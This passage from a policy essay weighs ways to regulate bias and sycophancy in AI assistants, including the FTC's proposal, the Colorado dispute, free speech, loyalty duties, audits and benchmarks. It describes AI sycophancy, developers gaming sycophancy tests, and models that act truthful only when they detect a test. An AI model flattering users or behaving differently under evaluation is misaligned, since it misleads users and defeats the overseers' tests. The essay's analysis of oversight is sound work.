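These objections would matter less in a case with good evidence. If investigators found an instruction to hide the Minneapolis study and an advertisement promising balanced answers on economic policy, the FTC could prove deception without relying on its theory about the whole industry.

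### Would the same reasoning reach flattery?

The FTC wrote its proposal about ideology, and the examples that commentators report don't include sycophancy, but its reasoning applies more broadly. Spencer Fane notes that a profit motive counts the same as a political one, and Moriarty argues that the proposal's logic would also cover hidden favours to advertisers or paid partners in product recommendations. The table applies this reasoning to several things a company might do without telling users.

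| What the company does | Does the FTC's reasoning reach it? | The company's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to omit studies that found job losses | Yes | It never promised neutrality |
| Lets a restaurant chain pay for favourable answers about wages | Yes | The answers contain nothing false |
| Knowingly releases a more sycophantic version because users return more often | Probably | Users expect a product they enjoy |
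| Trains on users' ratings and gets a sycophantic model by accident | Doubtful | It is a technical flaw, like a hallucination |
| Ends each answer with a question to prolong the conversation | Possibly | Users can see the question and ignore it |

The experiments on sycophancy give the FTC some of the evidence it lacks on ideology, because participants mistook agreeable chatbots for unbiased ones. But those chatbots were instructed to agree, and the FTC would still need to show that a particular company's marketing led people to expect something other than agreement.

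It would also have to show that the company steered the model on purpose. The proposal targets deliberate design, and sycophancy can emerge from training without anyone wanting it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o, but a company that now ran one, saw a bad score and released the model anyway because more users came back would find it hard to call the result an accident. Unfortunately, a company could protect itself by not running the test.

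Specific promises are easier to enforce. If internal records contradicted OpenAI's promises about ads and time spent in ChatGPT, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. This gives companies a reason to promise less, unless customers demand such promises or the law requires them.

Even a successful case might not help users much, because a company can remedy deception by disclosing what the assistant does. It could put a banner above every chat reading "This assistant may favour views you already hold." That would make its conduct lawful under the FTC's theory without making the assistant any more accurate. Luis would soon stop noticing the banner. In experiments, warnings helped people resist political persuasion but did little against a chatbot promoting e-books.

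### The dispute with Colorado

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when Section 5 of the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and he singled out Colorado's law.

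Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. PPC Land reports that on 27 April a federal court barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law until the state had written its rules and the court had ruled on the constitutional challenge. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes as "disclosure-focused". The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new law raises many of the same concerns, because a company could still be liable for discrimination by customers who use its product.

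Suppose a bank in Denver uses a model to rank loan applicants, and the model ranks people from one neighbourhood lower. If the developer adjusts the model to avoid liability, the FTC believes the change makes an accurate answer false. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer lawyers at NCLC, rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Either side could be right about a particular model. If people from that neighbourhood repay their loans as often as anyone else, the adjustment corrects an error, but if they don't, it may reduce accuracy to serve some other goal.

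The FTC's claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is weak, because a company can obey both. It can adjust its model as the state requires and tell users that it has done so, which the FTC accepts as a cure for deception. Sayyed and Moriarty both make this argument, though neither is defending Colorado's law. The FTC's remaining option is to argue that the state law obstructs the purposes of the federal one. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that it might do so by arguing that state laws may push companies into changes that they find difficult to disclose fully. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would be an unlikely advocate for that theory, because according to Moriarty he called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

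EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that only Congress can displace state AI laws wholesale, and that it has so far declined to do so. Even so, a company that faces a lawsuit from Colorado if it leaves its model unchanged, and one from the FTC if it changes the model without saying so, may put off complying with Colorado's law until a court has ruled.

### The First Amendment

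Freedom of speech is the main obstacle to a federal rule requiring accurate or neutral answers. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because they believed the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it chooses which posts to display and how. The Court wrote that the government may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

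Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF apply this to assistants. They argue that no neutral model exists underneath the company's choices, because raw training produces a system that continues text, and the company must decide what makes a good answer to turn it into an assistant. They consider those decisions editorial judgements, like a newspaper's. They ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its coverage or carry a prominent disclaimer, a move most Americans would call censorship.

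The groups also object to the disclaimer itself. The government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its products, but a statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. They are more open to requiring companies to disclose existing facts, such as a model's system prompt.

Opposition extends beyond the left. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports federal action against the growing number of state AI laws but warns the FTC against "algorithmic speech policing".

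These objections have good replies. The Constitution doesn't protect fraud or misleading advertising, and Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue that it is targeting only commercial claims. On Moriarty's reading, a company may make its assistant as left-wing or right-wing as it likes, provided it doesn't mislead customers about it. That is a much smaller burden than the Texas law, which dictated which posts platforms had to carry. The newspaper comparison also has a weakness, because readers usually know a paper's politics and everyone who buys it can see the same edition, whereas Luis can't see what his assistant tells Dana.

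*Moody* doesn't settle the question for assistants, either. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether a choice still counts as a person's expression when a company leaves it to a language model. The majority also didn't decide whether feeds are protected if they give users whatever their behaviour suggests they want, without applying the platform's own standards. An assistant trained to follow a written set of values resembles the editing the Court protected, while one tuned only to please each user seems closer to the feeds it left undecided. A rule against engagement-driven flattery might therefore have a better chance in court than a rule against political slant, although no court has tested this.

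Comparing an assistant to a professional adviser doesn't give the government much more power to regulate what it says. Sayyed cites *Chiles v. Salazar*, a March 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court strongly protected even licensed professionals from viewpoint-based rules when they talk to clients one to one.

The FTC's proposal is most vulnerable to the charge that it discriminates by viewpoint. As Sayyed points out, its examples concern "equity" and left-wing ideology, while it exempts safety refusals, which can frustrate a user just as much. He recommends a neutral rule that would apply to any undisclosed goal, provided the FTC can prove that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them. That rule would have less political appeal but would be much easier to defend, and it could cover an owner's conservative slant or a hidden sponsor as readily as a progressive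 cause.

### The fairness doctrine

From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Stations didn't have to give each side equal time, and they could choose the programme and the speaker.

The fairness doctrine's legal basis was the scarcity of frequencies. Only a few stations could broadcast in one area without interfering with each other, so the government licensed them and could ask licensees to serve the whole public. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this reasoning in 1969 in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, a case about a writer who wanted airtime to answer a radio preacher's attack on him. Five years later, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.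 An assistant needs no broadcasting licence, and one company's assistant doesn't prevent another from operating, so a fairness doctrine for assistants would probably fail for the same reason as the newspaper law.

The fairness doctrine did some good. From 1967 the FCC applied it to cigarette advertising, which forced stations to broadcast anti-smoking messages, and smoking declined while the messages ran. Civil-rights campaigners used it against WLBT, a Mississippi television station that had kept their views off the air, and a federal appeals court eventually overturned the renewal of its licence.

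But politicians could also use the fairness doctrine against broadcasters they opposed. In the 1960s, Democratic officials encouraged complaints against radio stations that aired right-wing programmes, hoping some would find it too expensive to keep broadcasting them. Stations also had a duty to cover controversial issues, but the FCC rarely enforced it, so a station could avoid most trouble by not covering them. In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine discouraged the coverage it was supposed to promote. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August.

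Political talk radio grew quickly afterwards, most of it conservative. This suggests that the doctrine had been suppressing some speech, but AM stations were also losing their music audiences to FM and needed something else to broadcast.

AI companies would have the same reason to keep their assistants quiet. Suppose an answer about the minimum wage earns a company 1 cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $50,000 penalty for bias. The expected penalty is 5 cents, so the company loses money on average by answering. If refusals carry no penalty, it will refuse or say as little as it can, and Dana and Luis could get hardly any answer.

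### Who decides what is neutral?

A government that enforces neutrality must give someone the power to judge it, and with it power over the answers everyone gets from AI assistants. An administration that opposes a higher minimum wage could treat the Minneapolis study as accurate and the research finding little job loss as ideology. Its successor could do the reverse under the same rule. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the FTC's theory for opposite ends. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF imagine a future commission deciding which statements about climate science or vaccine safety suppress accuracy.

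An agency might influence how AI assistants answer without winning a case, or even bringing one. Companies that sell to the government, need its approval for mergers or fear its investigations have reason to guess what officials want and adjust their assistants to match. Such informal changes are hard to challenge because there is no order for a court to strike down.

China openly requires political conformity in its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023. The rules require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. The same article requires companies to improve the accuracy and reliability of their answers. An answer can't count as accurate there if it includes a finding the state forbids, so officially accurate answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings leave out most of what happened.

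Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard for testing published in 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a permitted set that includes questions about China's political system and history. Chinese companies therefore have to give acceptable answers on some political subjects, whereas American broadcasters could protect themselves by avoiding controversy.

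The American measures differ greatly in degree. No federal rule requires an assistant to praise the government, companies can challenge the FTC in court, and they may keep a slant if they disclose it. Those protections matter more than the wording of the standard, because officials in both countries say they want truthful AI.

How much power a judge gains also depends on what the judge has to decide. Ruling on the true effect of a minimum wage requires an official view of economics. Checking whether an assistant helps supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage equally well doesn't require one, although someone still has to choose the topics and decide which positions deserve equal treatment. Checking whether a company kept its own published promises takes even less discretion, but a company that promised nothing would pass.

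## Which other rules and market arrangements could reward impartial assistants?

A rule can change what a company gains from a biased answer without making an official decide whether the answer was right. Regulators have tried similar rules in other industries. When American airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents searched for flights, regulators banned biased displays. British regulators banned the commissions that financial advisers earned from the firms whose products they recommended. Some lawyers would go further and make AI companies put their users' interests first.

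### A duty of loyalty

In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin proposes that the law treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in good faith for the people who depend on them. Users can't see what a company does with what it knows about them, so they have to trust it. Balkin would therefore make companies owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty. Loyalty means a company may not profit at its users' expense and must try to avoid conflicts of interest that would tempt it to. It couldn't escape the duty by disclosing its conduct in the terms of service.

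Balkin, a law professor, was writing about social media and would still allow targeted advertising. He and Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor, suggested that Congress shield companies from state regulation if they accept the duties. AI companies that face different laws in New York, California and Colorado might find that attractive.

The best-known critics of Balkin's proposal are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. In *Symposium*, they object that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. If advertisers are a company's only paying customers, it has little economic reason to put users first, and the proposal leaves that arrangement in place. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they also fear that the idea encourages complacency about the power of the largest platforms.

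The objection about shareholders isn't decisive, because a company's duty to its shareholders doesn't entitle it to break the law. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) points out that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. The objection about advertising is stronger, because a duty that conflicts with a company's main source of income would need constant enforcement.

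Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook, unlike a doctor, doesn't exercise professional judgement for each customer. Assistants come much closer to doing so. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, says the original proposal never took hold in law because platforms lacked the delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires. By contrast, Marks says, companies now market AI as an adviser, therapist or companion. Marks would forbid these companies to take kickbacks or exploit emotional reliance, and thinks courts could begin applying these rules without new legislation.

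Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation is necessary and propose a narrower duty. It would apply only when an AI agent acts for a user with delegated authority, for example by booking a hotel, and would begin with regulated sectors such as finance. The company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users toward its own or its partners' products against the users' interests. It would need users' consent to use their data for anything but the task, and before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act contains a similar ban on agents that serve their provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

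It isn't always clear who owes loyalty to whom. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what an agent does. If a travel site builds its booking assistant on another company's model, Luis may not know that either company has a stake in his choice. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tries to make loyalty testable by writing a contract with terms such as approved vendors and spending limits, and measuring the agent's behaviour against it. This method is better suited to booking a hotel than to answering a question about the minimum wage.

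### When the user wants agreement

Suppose Luis tells his assistant, "I've had a terrible week. Just tell me I'm right about the wage increase." A loyal human adviser could sympathise with him. The adviser could also write him the best case against the increase, because Luis would know he had asked for one side. But the adviser shouldn't tell him that all the evidence supports him, since he may rely on that when he decides whether to hire someone.

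A loyal company would therefore distinguish between what Luis knowingly asks for and what it infers from his behaviour that he prefers. If a company notices that he returns more often when his assistant agrees with him, and trains the assistant to agree more, it is profiting from a weakness he may not know he has.

Even so, a court might find no breach. In Balkin's account, a company manipulates users when it uses their information to induce decisions that benefit the company and harm the users. Luis could show harm if the assistant's exaggerations led him to close a profitable café, but hardly if they just made him more certain of a political opinion he already held.

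Loyalty also differs from impartiality. A loyal lawyer takes the client's side, and a loyal assistant might help Luis defeat the wage increase and help Dana pass it. The duty would stop a restaurant chain from buying influence over the answers they receive, but it wouldn't guarantee either of them a fair account of the other side.

In the United States, the duty might also conflict with freedom of speech. Balkin argues that the duty regulates a relationship of trust without restricting public debate. Khan and Pozen doubted that the Supreme Court would accept this argument, and the Court's 2026 decision protecting what licensed professionals say to clients supports their doubts. A duty limited to payments and personal data would probably be safer from legal challenge than one that covered opinions.

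### The airline screens

In the early 1980s, United's Apollo and American's Sabre reservation systems handled about 70 percent of the domestic airline revenue that US travel agents booked. These and other airline-owned systems could list their owners' flights first, and agents booked more passengers on those flights as a result. The owners didn't need to pay the agents for this. They collected the extra fares at the expense of rival airlines and of passengers who missed better flights.

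GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a 1983 analysis done for United that estimated the airline's revenue rose by 13 percent when a travel agent used its Apollo system instead of another airline's. United later pointed out that the estimate included sales it would have lost if a rival had signed up the agent.

Federal rules that took effect in November 1984 required airline reservation systems to display flights without bias. The rules also required the systems' owners to charge all airlines booking fees on the same terms and to share the systems' marketing data at a reasonable cost.

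The rules reduced the owners' extra revenue, but nobody measured by how much. Consultants for 11 competing airlines assumed that half of Apollo's advantage remained, while United assumed that none did. GAO found both assumptions arbitrary and recommended a study of how agents on different systems actually booked.

The owners also found other ways to profit. United and American set uniform booking fees that greatly increased what they charged airlines overall, though some paid less than before. GAO thought that subtler advantages probably remained, such as better information about the owner's empty seats and a "halo effect", in which agents automatically favoured the airline whose system they used. Thirteen years after the first rules took effect, the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) added two more to secure fair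 and complete displays.

The US government ended the rules in 2004. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) explains that US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. But the department kept the ban on biased screens for six more months because independent systems might start selling favourable placement to airlines. An assistant's owner could also be tempted to sell favourable placement, even if it has no products or politics of its own to promote.

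An inspector could check compliance with the ban on biased screens, since anyone could compare the order of the flights with their prices and departure times. A similar rule could require a shopping assistant to rank products by stated criteria that apply to every seller. A rule for the order of arguments in a political answer would be much harder to write.

### The ban on commissions

Until the end of 2012, British investment firms could pay commissions to the advisers who recommended their products. Clients might think the advice was free, but advisers earned more by recommending some products than others. New rules then ended those commissions, so clients had to pay for advice themselves. The rules also raised the qualifications advisers needed and required clearer disclosure.

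The *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, relied on an evaluation by outside consultants. They found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. Much of the change came suddenly, around the time of the commission ban, and other trends couldn't fully explain it. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. The regulator achieved this without ruling on which fund each client should have bought.

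The cost of advice seems to have risen for at least some clients, and the consultants couldn't tell whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down. Some people saw the true price of advice for the first time and decided it wasn't worth paying. Banks and some advisers had left the market, mainly before the ban. In 2014 it was too early to tell whether advice had improved. There was little evidence then that it had become much harder to get, but the debate about an "advice gap" continued for years.

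For assistants, the closest equivalent is a ban on payments that influence recommendations. It would cost OpenAI little if its ads really don't affect ChatGPT's answers, and it would stop a travel site from favouring whichever airline paid the highest commission. A company could still favour its own products, so the ban would need to be paired with a rule like the one for airline screens.

A ban on all advertising would be more disruptive. To replace the $2 billion a year that ads were earning before the holidays, OpenAI would need about 21 million more subscribers at $8 a month. That is less than 2 percent of its weekly users, but if too few people subscribed, OpenAI might make the free version worse.

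Neither ban would stop flattery, because a client who pays directly can still dismiss an adviser who gives unwelcome advice.

### Auditors who can see real conversations

Outsiders can send an assistant test questions, but usually only the company and the user see a real conversation. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that auditors need a legal right to data, because companies can withdraw voluntary access. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political ads in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a public research tool, in 2024.

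The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get platform data. But Belli notes that the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced models rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. California's newer law on children's chatbots does require independent audits.

An auditor with access to usage data could take 2,000 real conversations in which users voiced a political opinion, reverse the opinion in each, and have the assistant answer again with its memory of the user switched on. This would test the finished product on questions people really ask. If the assistant changed which studies it cited to suit the opinion in 9 percent of cases, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. The auditor could run the test on the company's own computers, with names removed, and publish only the totals.

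Auditors could also examine how the company makes decisions. Georgetown Law suggests asking whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages, who approved each update, and whether longer memory makes harmful answers more common. Auditors could answer these questions without taking a position on political issues such as the minimum wage.

An auditor that depends on the company it audits for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies do. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and charging companies a fixed fee.

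### Public tests, and how to cheat on them

Published test scores could help people choose an assistant on more than how pleasant it is. They could matter even more to schools and employers, which choose assistants for other people and don't receive the flattery themselves. But Ye and colleagues warn that test results are hard to compare when researchers mean different things by sycophancy.

Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests whether a model gives in when a user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a wrong answer. It also tests whether the model accepts correct suggestions, which matters because a model that never changed its answers would resist every wrong suggestion. Suppose one model accepts 90 percent of correct suggestions and 30 percent of wrong ones, while another accepts 5 percent of each. The second model looks better if the test counts only the wrong suggestions accepted,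 even though it is no more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model protects the user's self-image, which a test of factual answers would miss. A useful public label would report the two results separately, as a food label does with sugar and salt.

Answers in a political bias audit can also reflect what the auditor appears to want. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the same questions and changing only who was asking. A tester should therefore ask the questions as several kinds of people and publish the range of results.

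A company could improve its score on a published test without improving its assistant. The simplest way is to train on the questions and their correct answers. It could also generate thousands of similar questions and train on those. The model might then learn to stand firm in a multiple-choice quiz but still give in to Luis in an ordinary conversation.

When a company tests several versions of an assistant and chooses the one with the best score, that score can understate the version's sycophancy. Suppose 20 versions each have a true sycophancy rate of 10 percent, and the company tests each on 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 7.5 percent through luck alone.

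The most deliberate way to cheat would be to make a model behave differently when it detects a test. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn in *Truthful AI* (2021) that a developer could build a system that seems truthful until some special condition triggers its lies. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road.

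Testers can catch some of this by keeping some questions secret. If a model gives in on 5 percent of published questions and 10 percent of equally difficult secret ones, its developer has probably trained it to do well on the published ones. About 435 questions of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

A secret question doesn't stay secret for long, though, because the company receives it as soon as a tester sends it to the assistant. Testers therefore need to replace questions after using them, and to send them from accounts that look like ordinary users'. They can then publish the old questions so critics can check whether they were fair. For political tests, groups with opposing views could each write half of a large pool of questions, from which the tester draws at random. A company could still prepare by training its model to resist pressure on every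 kind of question, which would be a real improvement.

### Certification and truthfulness

Evans and colleagues wanted to establish standards for AI truthfulness before AI produced a large share of what people read. They distinguished a truthful system, whose statements are true, from an honest one, which says what it believes. They preferred truthfulness because an outsider can check a statement without knowing what a model believes. A rule requiring only honesty could also reward a model for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

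No system can always be right, so "Truthful AI" proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as systems improved. Certification bodies would test whether a system was reliably truthful, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged. Industry could set up these bodies, or the law could require them.

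Suppose an assistant tells Dana's daughter, Maya, that no study has found job losses from a higher minimum wage. If nine out of ten comparable assistants identify that claim as false, the tenth's error is hard to excuse. The standard would therefore cover agreement with a factual error, which the new laws on flattery handle poorly. But an assistant that told Luis only about studies he liked could still meet the standard, because everything it said would be true.

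None of the American or European laws described earlier applies this standard to ordinary answers. The FTC's proposal leaves out technical mistakes, and the companies' own rules and tests have no outside certifier.

Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge what is true, a danger that China's rules illustrate. To reduce the risk, they suggested targeting only egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories, and not tying those bodies too closely to their past rulings. A certificate for resisting sycophancy would carry less risk, because certifiers can compare a model's answers to different users without settling every disputed fact.

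### Disclosing what a model is trained to maximise

OpenAI did not explain how it had rewarded its flattering GPT-4o update in training until it had withdrawn the update. A law could require companies to disclose this information before each release, along with the usage figures that influenced which version they chose. A false disclosure could then be grounds for a deception case.

Disclosure might also make a company look for problems it would otherwise miss. Evans and colleagues describe how a developer that trains a system to win clicks may not realise that the system wins them with falsehoods. Once the developer finds out, it may have little incentive to fix a product that is doing well.

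Publishing the effects of training would be more useful than publishing only a list of rewards. The list wouldn't reveal much by itself, because the same slight preference for agreement can have a small or a large effect depending on other training settings. A company might have to report, for instance, that a new version brought back 2 percent more users each week and endorsed false claims 4 percentage points more often.

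Luis probably wouldn't read such a report. British advisers have to label their advice "independent" or "restricted", and the FCA found that the rules hadn't improved clients' understanding of those labels. But journalists, rivals and large customers would read it, and an executive who saw those two numbers side by side might hesitate to approve a release.

### Liability for foreseeable harm

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care toward minors. The companies would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, test their products and publish the results. Lawmakers could extend the same principle to adults. A company could no longer protect itself by avoiding tests, because a court would ask what a careful company should have known.

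Suppose an untested update would seriously harm 20 people, courts would award $5 million in each successful case, and one victim in ten would win. The company's expected cost would be $10 million. A $1 million testing programme that prevented half of the harm would reduce that cost by $5 million.

Now suppose the update makes 10 million people slightly too sure of their political views. None of them can prove a loss, so the company expects to pay nothing. Liability is therefore better suited to delusional spirals and dangerous medical advice than to one-sided answers about wages. It may also make companies too cautious, since people rarely sue over an answer they didn't get.

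Liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay. Character.AI, which faces claims that its chatbots contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the company's technology to stay in use under licence, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would have their own reasons to ask for test results.

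### Easier switching

In the 1980s, a travel agency that left United's or American's reservation system early had to pay 80 percent of the fees remaining on its contract. People can leave an AI assistant without such a penalty, but they may lose its memory of their projects and preferences. A right to move that information to a rival in a usable form would make it easier for people to leave an assistant they no longer trusted.

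Britain's reforms suggest that customers' ability to compare services matters too. When the commission ban simplified online investment platforms' charges, customers shopped around more and the charges fell.

But easier switching rewards companies for giving people whatever they want, and some people will switch to an assistant that flatters them more. The information they take with them could make this worse, because models tend to be more sycophantic when they have a profile of the user. Dana should be able to transfer her documents without also transferring one company's guesses about her politics.

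Another of Balkin's reasons for favouring competition is that governments and campaigners will press large companies to suppress speech they dislike, so it is safer to have many companies with different values than to depend on one.

### Publicly funded assistants

A publicly funded assistant wouldn't need advertisers or subscribers. If 10 million people each sent 100 messages a month, at 1 cent per message, the service would cost $120 million a year to run, plus the cost of obtaining a model.

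A public service could also be narrower. When Britain gave people more freedom over their pension savings in 2015, it offered many of them free, impartial guidance alongside the paid advice already on the market. A city could fund an assistant that explained council proposals to Dana and Luis. The danger is that the council proposing the wage increase would also be paying for the explanation. Independent funding for several years at a time would reduce the council's influence, though managers who had to justify their budget might still want people to use the assistant as much as possible.

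Balkin considers surveillance the larger problem with government-run search engines and social media. The state would hold the personal data that companies now collect, and he doubts that police and intelligence agencies would willingly leave it alone. For social media, he suggests that the government could provide only the basic system and let private groups build services on top of it. Applied to assistants, this could mean that universities, newspapers and unions each adapt a public model. That would prevent the government from controlling every answer, but people might choose the version that already shared their views.

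### Comparing the remedies

The last two columns of the table are judgements, because most of these remedies have little or no record with AI assistants.

| Remedy | Whose incentive changes | What someone must be able to observe | Ease of evasion | Risk of political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Developers, and businesses that build on their models | Payments, steering and use of personal data | Easy when the harm is small and hidden | Low for payments, higher for opinions |
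| Ban on paid recommendations | Sellers and the companies they pay | Contracts and payments | Moderate, because a company can favour its own products | Low |
| Neutral ranking of products | Owners with something to sell | The ranking and its criteria | Moderate, because bias can move elsewhere | Low |
| Independent audits | Developers | Real conversations and release decisions | Hard if the company can't choose its auditor | Moderate |
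| Public tests and certificates for sycophancy | Developers, through their customers | Answers to fresh questions from different users | Easy with fixed questions, harder with rotating ones | Low |
| Public tests and certificates for slant | Developers, through their customers | Answers to mirrored political requests | Easy with fixed questions, harder with rotating ones | Moderate, because someone must choose the topics |
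| Ban on negligent falsehoods | Developers | Whether a statement was clearly false | Easy, by selecting true statements | High |
| Disclosure of training objectives | Developers, through the press and large customers | Rewards, release criteria and their effects | Easy if the wording is vague | Low |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Developers and their insurers | An injury and its cause | Hard for severe harm, unless the company can't pay | Low to moderate |
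| Easier switching | Companies that rely on users staying put | Whether users can move their data | Moderate, by making exports hard to use | Low |
| Publicly funded assistant | Private companies that face a free rival | Its funding, instructions and answers | Easy for a government that controls the budget | High |
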